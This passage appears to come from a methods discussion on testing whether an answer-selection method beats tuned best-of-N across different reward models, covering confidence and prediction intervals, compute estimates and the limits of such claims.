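The minimal design can support a claim such as "With this policy model on this task, the method beat tuned best-of-N by 3.5 points with reward model A (95% interval 0.7 to 6.3) and by 3.0 points with reward model B (0.2 to 5.8)." If the second interval includes zero, the study found an advantage with A and an inconclusive result with B. Neither result would show that the method is robust to the choice of reward model, since two wins out of two would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

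The full design takes fairly little compute for methods that select from finished answers. With 16 answers per prompt, three policy models would write 96,000 answers for one set of 2,000 prompts. At the speed Malik and colleagues report, six 8-billion-parameter reward models could score all of them in about ten hours on one GPU. Longer answers, larger reward models and human grading would add time.

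With invented numbers, a study could report, "Across six lineages, the method beat tuned best-of-N by 2.6 points on average (95% interval 1.0 to 4.2) and won with all six." These numbers imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between lineages, which gives a 95% prediction interval of −1.6 to 6.8 points for a seventh lineage. The study should report that interval too, because it is the relevant range for someone using a different reward model. It should also name the population, for example "public reward models with 1 to 70 billion parameters," since the tested models are not a random sample of all reward models that exist or will exist.

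If a method selects from the same pool as best-of-N, no test design can support the claim that it beats best-of-N "with any reward model", because it can at most tie when the reward model is perfect.
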